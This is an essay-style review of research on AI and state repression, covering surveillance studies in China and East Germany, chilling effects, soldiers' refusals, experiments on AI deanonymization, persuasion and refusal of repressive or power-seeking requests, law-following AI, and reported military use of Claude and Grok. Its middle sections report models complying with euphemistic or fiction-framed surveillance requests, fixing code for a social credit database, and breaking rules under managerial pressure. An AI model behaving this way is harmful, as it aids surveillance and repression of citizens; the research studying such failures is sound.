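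The finding about police staff is the most relevant to the argument that AI can replace people who might refuse orders. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, where officers have to face crowds.

### Who gets arrested

Unrest can fall because people are content or because the police have arrested the organisers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who can't tell which citizens are determined opponents has to keep everyone reasonably happy with welfare and public services. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, and arresting those few people costs less than providing benefits to millions.

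Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added tools for monitoring the internet. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and some 280 finished later. After 2005, local security spending grew 11.6% more in the early prefectures than in the others. A second model, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, puts the difference at 3.6%. Xu treats the two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

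The second stage put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and city districts. Xu counted political detentions there using a US congressional commission's database, which contained 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. The cameras added about 0.095 detentions per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. That is about 63 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot areas, though the human rights groups that supply the records certainly miss many cases. The result holds when Xu leaves out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

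By 2017 the pilot areas no longer had more detentions than the other areas. Xu suggests that the police might already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The first would mean that the surveillance had succeeded completely, and the second that its power was temporary.

Xu's findings on welfare also match the theory. In counties with early systems, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, and welfare spending by about 31 million less. This would support the argument that a government which needs its citizens less will do less for them. As further support, Xu reports that in areas with street cameras, the grain harvest was 4.7% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the cotton harvest 12% smaller. Xu interprets this as local governments neglecting agriculture. However, the harvests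 could also have been smaller because the pilot areas were urbanising faster than the others, in which case they weren't a fair comparison. That possibility weakens the evidence on public services more than the evidence on detentions, because before the last and largest group of pilots got its cameras, detentions there had followed almost the same path as elsewhere.

### Surveillance technology in democracies

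Democracies also buy surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals for the technology between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 purchases each and all other countries averaged 8.5, partly because the democracies are richer.

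Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections declined at around the same time. Neither pattern appeared in mature democracies. This is some of the best statistical evidence that strong institutions limit the political damage from surveillance technology. But the measure of election quality covers whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors are present. Police could use cameras to intimidate protest organisers without changing any of these. The data also omit unannounced purchases and domestically made technology, and the second omission matters a great deal for the United States.

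Christian Davenport and David Armstrong, in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), compared countries between 1976 and 1996 and found that becoming somewhat more democratic did little to reduce killings, torture and political imprisonment until a country passed a fairly high threshold of democracy. These abuses are much cruder than reading someone's messages. The chapter *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* argues that new technology is changing how all states repress, including democracies. A measure based on torture would not detect that change. The FBI operations that the Church Committee exposed had continued for years while the United States held free elections.

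Courts in a democracy can stop a surveillance programme, but they often act late. In 2020 the Baltimore police began flying planes that photographed most of the city during daylight, so that analysts could trace people's movements to and from crime scenes. In 2021, after the city had ended the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to use the images this way.

### The legacy of the Stasi

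Surveillance can harm a society long after it stops. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) studies the informers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Stasi's regional offices had some freedom over how many informers to recruit, so neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border could have very different numbers even if they were otherwise similar. The paper compares such counties to separate the effect of informers from the effect of local conditions that might have attracted them.

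After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties had less trust in one another and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), found that people in these counties took part in fewer social activities and that more of them moved away. The method depends on the assumption that the border counties differed mainly in how many informers they had. Regional governments could also have differed in other ways, though East Germany's centralised system makes that less of a problem than in most countries.

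It isn't clear that software would do the same harm. A Stasi informer might be a colleague or a friend, and people who discovered this had good reason to stop trusting colleagues and friends. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, compared the two in a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds discouraged students from civic participation, but digital surveillance damaged trust less. Students in China may not answer such questions frankly. If the result is right, though, surveillance by AI could keep people from organising without the social damage that made the Stasi so hated, and the public might object to it less.

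### Reading and searching after Snowden

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect in democracies comes from June 2013, when internet users suddenly learned from the Snowden disclosures how much the US government could see. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after that month. The 48 articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic fell by nearly 30%, and it fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive (Citizen Lab, *Chilling Effects*, 2016).

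A before-and-after comparison could make a gradual decline look sudden. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it, and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, puts this immediate drop at over 30%. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic to check that readers hadn't simply left the site.

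Two problems remain. The Signpost notes that figures combining desktop and mobile readers go back only to 2015, and people were moving to phones throughout the period Penney studied, but that shift was gradual and can't easily explain a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may be a bigger problem. It gave people a reason to look up terrorism just before the disclosures, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. Comparing the articles with Wikipedia's total traffic doesn't rule this out.

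Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and its main trading partners over the same period. They asked people to rate how much trouble each search term might cause with the government and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. Searches fell most for terms that scored high on both, including some about health. The falls were only a few per cent, far smaller than the drop Penney found. Penney preferred Wikipedia partly because it publishes actual page views, whereas Google publishes an index of how popular a search is. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions an earlier analysis in which the dip after the first leaks disappeared within a few months.

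An experiment can separate the effect of knowing about surveillance from the effects of other news. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) studied 255 American internet users, reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity, then asking participants whether they would comment on a post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. The effect appeared mainly among people who considered the surveillance justified, so even those who approve of being watched may speak less freely because of it.

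Some people in democracies probably avoid lawful reading and speech when they learn of surveillance, but how many do so, and for how long, is much less certain. The effect depends on what people believe, so a secret programme has no chilling effect until someone reveals it. A government that wants to avoid this effect therefore has an incentive to keep its surveillance secret.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

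Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Campaigns that were mainly nonviolent succeeded about 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Success was considerably more likely when soldiers or police changed sides, though part of this correlation must exist because soldiers abandon governments that already seem about to fall. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had fallen below 34%. She attributed this partly to governments learning to respond more effectively and partly to movements becoming smaller and relying too much on street protests.

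The sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared three Arab uprisings of 2011 to find out why some armies stay loyal. Egypt's army declined to save President Mubarak, and Syria's split. Bahrain's forces, which the Sunni monarchy had recruited from fellow Sunnis and from abroad, obeyed orders to suppress a mostly Shia protest movement. Rulers who choose their soldiers carefully can thus reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse orders, even without AI, but this method is slow and expensive and leaves rulers dependent on the group they favour.

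Leipzig is the classic case of a successful refusal to repress protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the city in front of thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia. Some militia members had refused to turn out. Three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and when the acting party leader in Leipzig could not get a decision from Berlin, he let the march go ahead. Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. The East German government knew a great deal about the opposition from its informers, but that evening this information was much less useful to it than men willing to shoot would have been.

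Four months earlier, soldiers in Beijing had obeyed orders to move against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it in the assault. The army removed and later imprisoned him, and his former troops took part under other officers. The soldiers killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in Poland. The commander said that the older men could step out if they didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once. That is about 2.5%, close to the 3% in the worked example with 100 people. More men found ways to avoid shooting once the killing had begun, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500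 people that day.

The claim in *Liberty by Design* that most soldiers would never fire on civilians doesn't fit this record. The record also weakens the arithmetic about refusal, which holds only if a single refusal stops the order. In Beijing and Józefów, others replaced those who refused. Refusal protects citizens when it spreads, or when nobody else can fill the refuser's position in time. Needing many people therefore protects citizens less than the arithmetic suggests, but Leipzig shows that it does protect them. A government that replaces most of those people with software leaves fewer among whom a refusal could spread.

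Officials in democracies have carried out abusive orders too. In 1942 the US Army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. The Census Bureau helped by supplying counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944. At the time, finding people in the records took clerks and punch-card machines.

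### Mass armies and the vote

Governments that needed millions of soldiers may have had to offer them something in return. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examined 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments introduced very high taxes on the rich mainly when they fought wars with mass armies. The top rate of American income tax went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute such increases to the argument that it was only fair for the rich to pay more when the poor had to send their sons to fight.

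*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew when railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth century when precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less valuable. AI could further reduce the value of large armies.

The evidence linking armies to the vote is more mixed. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, after a war in which many men without a vote had served. But Prussia had conscription for most of the nineteenth century, and until 1918 it kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and most of those in the South still couldn't vote until the 1960s. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), found that European governments between 1820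 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries, which suggests they feared their own citizens.

The theory of gradual disempowerment also requires that governments take rights back when they no longer need soldiers. There is little sign of this so far. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans did not lose the vote. Rights may be harder to remove than to withhold, because the people who have them can use them to resist. An army that needs fewer recruits still depends on workers and taxpayers, so the end of conscription tests only part of the theory.

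### What surveillance has achieved against crime and terrorism

Surveillance has also prevented crimes, though its benefits, like its harms, vary. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violent crime.

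Facial recognition may reduce serious violence. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities that adopted it at different times and found lower rates of serious violence afterwards, with no widening of racial gaps in arrests for those crimes. In 2022, many of the same researchers had reported that police departments using the technology had larger racial disparities in arrests. The later study is more convincing because it follows cities over time. Still, cities choose when to buy the technology and may make other reforms at the same time.

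The most useful comparison for terrorism comes from the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which studied two surveillance programmes in 2014 with access to classified files. It found no case in which the Section 215 phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The targeted Section 702 programme did much better, giving the first warning of an unknown terrorist or plot, usually abroad, in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed. The agencies selected the examples, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking them.

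This is evidence against the assumption that more data about residents always makes a country safer. A frontier model might still find patterns in bulk data that analysts in 2014 missed. An agency that makes this argument should be able to test it on old records from cases with known outcomes.

### From China's cameras to frontier models

Xu's results on detentions transfer least well to the United States. American police can't openly imprison people for joining an association or criticising the government, and courts would release most people the police tried to hold on those grounds. The nearest American equivalents would be selective prosecution, visa cancellations and repeated airport searches. None of the statistical studies measures whether better surveillance makes these more common, so the absence of evidence from democracies is only weakly reassuring.

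The findings about labour should transfer much better, because they depend on what the technology does and not on who governs. If facial recognition makes existing cameras useful and lets the police hire fewer patrol officers in China, similar software could do the same in Chicago. The differences between the countries do matter for whether the police then abuse the software.

Evidence from older technology could also lead us to underestimate frontier models. In Xu's theory, a government's main difficulty is finding out what each citizen thinks. A camera records where people go, and the police have to guess their opinions from that. A model that reads people's messages and posts has much more direct evidence of their opinions, though it will misread jokes, quotations and people who are careful about what they write.

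The safest countries in these studies already had strong institutions, and researchers classified them by the institutions they had at the time. A surveillance system can outlast those institutions. If a mature democracy builds one and its courts and elections later weaken, the new government will inherit the system.

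## Experiments on AI models

Experiments can measure how well a frontier model works out who someone is or changes what they think, which studies of cameras and informers can't do. They can also test whether models refuse to help with repression. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and few of the refusal tests resemble a situation where an official gives an unlawful order.

### Naming anonymous writers

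People who criticise a government under a pseudonym have usually been safe because unmasking them would take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this work instead. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

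At that price, an agency could investigate 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. At the same success rate, it would correctly identify about 67,000 people and attach the wrong name to about 7,400 accounts.

An agency would probably do worse than this, because people who link a forum account to their CV aren't hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that the agent should be no more likely to guess wrongly about other people. Even if they are right, a larger share of its answers would be wrong. Suppose it correctly named only 10% of people who hide carefully and gave a wrong name for 7% of them. About four in ten of the names it gave would then be wrong, which is a serious problem if the police act on them.

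In another test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's forum account among about 89,000. Models summarised the posts, found the 100 most similar candidates, chose one and rated their confidence in the match. When the researchers set the confidence cutoff so that 99% of matches were right, this method found 45% of the accounts. An older technique that compares listed details such as employers and cities found 0.1%. Larger pools make the task harder, but only gradually. The researchers project that the method would still find 27% of accounts among 100 million candidates with 90% of matches right, though that pool is more than a thousand times the size of the largest they tested.

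One author works for Anthropic, and the results support the company's case for its surveillance limit. But most of the team works elsewhere, and the paper reports how often the agent was wrong. To prevent misuse, it describes the agent only in outline, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The paper's claim about ability is modest: the agent mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would have noticed, but changed the cost of the work.

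### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main ones, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Those who talked to the AI moved about 14 points further towards its side than people who had chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people about 8 points, even though they had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. After practising against the AI that beat them, the debaters still moved people 4 points less than it did.

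The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more, with 294 words per reply to their 54. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

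*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on tailored messages. One study found that matching a message to the reader's psychological profile made it significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. This mixed evidence suggests that a government's records on its citizens may add less to its persuasive power than the theory assumes.

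The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a government could hold its conversations in the last week of a campaign, when fading would matter little. The points are on a scale of agreement, not shares of the vote, so they don't show how many people would switch parties.

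A million 14-minute conversations would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, whereas a model could hold them all at once. Getting people to talk would be harder, because a million people would still have to give up 14 minutes each, and the participants in these experiments were paid. The conversations can also affect behaviour. In the last experiment, people who could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 15p more after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

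### Requests for help with repression

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall wrote that nobody had systematically measured how models respond to requests about political power. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation, and varied how openly he asked.

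Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 about half and DeepSeek V3.2 about a fifth. All five complied more often when Hall used euphemisms. In the hardest version, he asked for a routine change to existing software, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database. All five models complied almost every time, even though the code made its authoritarian purpose obvious.

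The coding result probably matters more than the refusals, because staff at a repressive agency would spend much more time asking a model to fix bugs than asking it to design an authoritarian regime. Hall concludes that models can't yet evaluate the systems they work on, but that may be only part of the problem, since in one case Claude flagged "a significant concern" about the code and made the change anyway. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

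*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) found much more compliance with direct requests. Between March and May 2026, the public ChatGPT website gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, and to 40 of 55 surveillance requests disguised as fiction, research or similar. In one answer, ChatGPT first declined to help identify dissidents, then described how a government could combine cameras, phone records and social media to find protest organisers.

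Some of Hussain and Vincent's requests were fairly ordinary, such as monitoring delivery drivers, and a single person judged the answers. They also developed their prompts by trial and error, so the 60% is the rate for those prompts, not for surveillance requests to ChatGPT in general. The wording of the requests helps reconcile the two studies. Hall's direct requests usually stated a political aim, while many of Hussain and Vincent's described a technical task. A model may refuse to help "suppress dissidents" but still explain how to match faces from 500 cameras.

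Experiments on influence operations have had similar results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from more than 2,100 real operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most would help at least some of the time. Models that anyone can download may refuse even less often. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) got one of them, Mistral-7B, to comply with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in areas such as propaganda and political manipulation.

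These differences weaken the hope that every copy of a well-trained model would refuse an unlawful order. A government with several suppliers can send the order to whichever model is most compliant. The Pentagon already buys Grok, which complied with half of Hall's direct requests.

### Requests to take power

Repression is easier to recognise than an attempt to gain power, which may be legitimate. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 requests in which a user wants to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it from them. The settings range from offices to governments. They sent each request once to each of 24 models, half American and half Chinese.

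On average, the models refused 3% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 15% of requests to reduce another party's power, and 24% of requests to take that power. They also responded to the scale of a power grab, refusing to help take power from an individual 14% of the time and from a whole society 41% of the time. Average refusal rates on power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35% across models.

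The other 59% does not measure help with coups, because the researchers left out illegal and harmful means, and taking power from someone can include winning an election. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test of eight models, turning it on reduced refusals, so current systems may resist less than these figures suggest.

### Refusals that protect governments

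A model that refuses more requests isn't always better for citizens. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or something else caused the pattern.

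The problem extends beyond Chinese models. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of various governments. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that allow it.

Models can also defer to a rule simply because it is a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked models from seven families to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. If a government's version of a model carries out orders while the public version declines to help people resist them, training models to refuse could widen the gap in power between the state and its citizens.

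### AI that follows the law

When a company trains a model to refuse repressive requests, the company decides what counts as repressive. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the law as the standard instead. The paper concerns agents that can do computer work as well as a human expert, and argues that developers should design them to obey human laws even when instructed to break them. If a court had ordered an agency to keep certain records and an official told the agent to delete them, the agent would refuse.

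In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them state power. Their proposal would place legal duties on the agents without making them legal persons with rights.

Law-following AI would address much of the complaint that nobody elected the companies, since legislatures would write the rules. It would also lose some of the protection that company limits offer, because it refuses only what is illegal. In the example of the protest and the million phones, a law-following model could help with nearly every step. The Privacy Act's limits on political files might be an obstacle, but if one protester had broken a window, someone would have to decide whether that justified 5,000 profiles.

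If the agency's own lawyers decide whether an order is legal, the model will stop an official who is pursuing a private grudge but not a government that has adopted a convenient reading of the law. If the developer trains its own interpretation into the model, the company is back in the position that critics object to. The model could instead predict how a court would rule, but then software would be settling questions that judges haven't decided. The safest design would probably have the model stop and send disputed orders to a judge or another independent reviewer. That could work for a surveillance request that can wait a day, but not for a missile attack.

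Officials could object that a model which refuses them is unaccountable. A soldier who disobeys can explain himself to a court martial, which can punish him if he was wrong. A model has no liberty or career to lose, and the reason it gives may not be what caused the refusal. A good reply is that the official can still ask a person to do the work, who will then be answerable for it. But this requires the agency to have kept enough people who know how to do it.

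It is also unclear whether developers can build such a system. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical obstacles and the idea of legal duties without personhood. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve current models as purchasing assistants in a company. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each led to large failures to follow the rules. Stating the penalty for a violation could make this worse, because an agent could then treat the penalty as a cost and decide that breaking the law was worthwhile.

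Instructions can change this behaviour in either direction. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents did commercial tasks in which they could choose copyrighted material. Open models chose much more of it when users told them to dismiss the law, while proprietary models changed less. Telling agents to obey the law greatly reduced violations in every model family. People given the same tasks with no mention of copyright broke the rules about as often as the proprietary models, so human staff aren't a perfect standard either. A manager's demand to ignore a rule is similar to an unlawful order, although purchasing and copyright are very different from policing.

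### Published rules and government versions

Some developers have written rules for their models about helping people gain power. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's rule against helping to concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's rule against eroding civic participation. Anthropic's rule appears in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of that document, quotes its instruction to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to consider whether someone seeking power is using a fair process, is still subject to courts, elections or other checks, and is acting openly.

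These are sensible questions, but they may not come up when a model is given only a bug report. They also may not apply to the customers who matter most here. The constitution covers "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the critique quotes a statement that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The critique concludes that the constitution does not govern the military version, but the quoted words show only that it might not.

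Testing public models cannot settle this, because agencies use versions with different training. All the experiments described here used public models, and the refusals that Judge Lin described in the Anthropic case came from the ordinary commercial Claude. There is reason to expect government versions to refuse less. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals of legitimate military questions as a fault to remove. That is reasonable when a soldier asks about explosives, but the same training might also remove refusals that protect civilians.

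Public models already answer most questions about military law. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1% of the questions and answered 93% correctly. But a model that knows the rule against an unlawful attack might still help plan one. An inspector general with access to classified systems could run Hall's scenarios on the government versions and publish only the refusal rates, which would reveal little about any operation.

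## Observed uses by security agencies

Evidence of what agencies do with the AI models on their own networks comes from officials' statements, court records, and reporting with named or anonymous sources, because tests of the public versions can't show it. Officials choose what to announce. Lying in a sworn declaration is punishable, but parties usually file declarations to win a case. Anonymous sources often know more, but outsiders can't question them, and multiple articles repeating the same anonymous account don't corroborate it.

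### How a language model fits into Maven

The best-documented military use is in the Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of Project Maven and that Palantir operates. It lets staff search satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and other intelligence in one place. A Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

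Much of Maven is older software, such as programs that recognise vehicles and buildings in images. The Pentagon began adding Claude in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track supplies and summarise intelligence from the field, according to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. According to the BBC's anonymous sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts gather and organise images in Maven, then feed the data to Claude or another language model for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also use the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, which had an interest in presenting its product favourably.

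In this arrangement, the model condenses raw intelligence into a one-page brief for the officer who decides. The officer can question what the brief contains but can't easily notice what it leaves out.

Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of the 2,000-person targeting staff for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”* repeats the comparison in an article about Claude, but Probasco published it before the Pentagon added Claude to Maven. If the comparison is fair, older software had already removed from this work 99% of the people who might have refused an order or noticed a mistake.

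Everyday use is more limited. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents or connect a model to email on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI platform. Other users may have more access, since the platform's staff were teaching sailors to build agents in July.

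### The capture of Maduro

Sources told The Washington Post that planners had used Claude to prepare the capture of Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, according to Mail.ru. Michael's public account of his dispute with Anthropic implies that Claude had some part in it, but he did not describe what Claude did. The preparation could have involved tasks far removed from firing a weapon, such as choosing a route or summarising reports about Maduro's guards.

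Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, so any direct role in the gunfire would probably have broken its terms. This is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which Anthropic had narrowed its demands to two limits and told the Pentagon it had no objection to the operation. Fortune may have been describing an older or more general policy. The public evidence about the raid shows that the military used Claude for serious operations, but not that the military broke either of the disputed limits.

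### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced his designation of Anthropic. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, confirmed that the military was using AI and said it "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg.

The strongest evidence comes from an air pollution lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, brought against xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, swore that Grok was in use within Maven. He also swore that Maven had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Pakistan Today (2026).

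The department's lawyers went further and said that Grok itself had "enabled" those strikes, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Stanley's testimony, as reported, doesn't support that. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) notes that Claude was the first model in Maven, and the Post's sources said Claude was still powering it when the war began. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had approved Grok for classified work only that week. Claude therefore probably did more than Grok in the first four days. The lawyers had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to keep xAI's turbines running.

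According to Gizmodo, they also told the court that Grok was one of only three models able to support critical missions on secret and top-secret networks. With so few alternatives, a refusal by a single supplier matters more than one would expect from the number of AI companies.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but officers may have spent longer than that on each, since staff may have prepared many targets before the war and can review several at once. If 50 officers had worked 12 hours a day over those four days, each target could have received 72 minutes of one officer's time. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people checked the targets, so the pace of the strikes alone can't show whether human approval was a formality.

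Official statements about which model the military was using have also been unreliable, or at least incomplete. Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", and that users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster. But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael may have meant only part of the system. In October, the department told the BBC and MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*) that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Voters have little hope of following what the model on the department's main intelligence platform does if senior officials can't give a clear public account of which model it is.

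### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. By June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an unnamed US official said a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault.

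The role of AI is much less certain. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and an over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The investigators' report was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check what "over-reliance" meant. It could have meant that software proposed the building as a target from an old record, that a model wrote a summary that omitted the age of the images, or that staff trusted the system so much that they skipped their own checks. The published accounts don't establish whether the AI was a language model, let alone whether it was Claude.

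Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the Minab strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine". He said that officers commonly work from outdated images, but that an image is only the start of checking a target. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI, but AI could make it more common by producing targets faster than staff can check them.

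Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Anthropic CEO Says Company Unaware of How Claude Was Used in Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision had been "obeyed". The Next Web (2026) reasonably found the two statements difficult to reconcile, since he could only have been relying on the military's general practice. Paul (2026), in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*, quotes him as saying that this kind of use "doesn't even violate our red lines".

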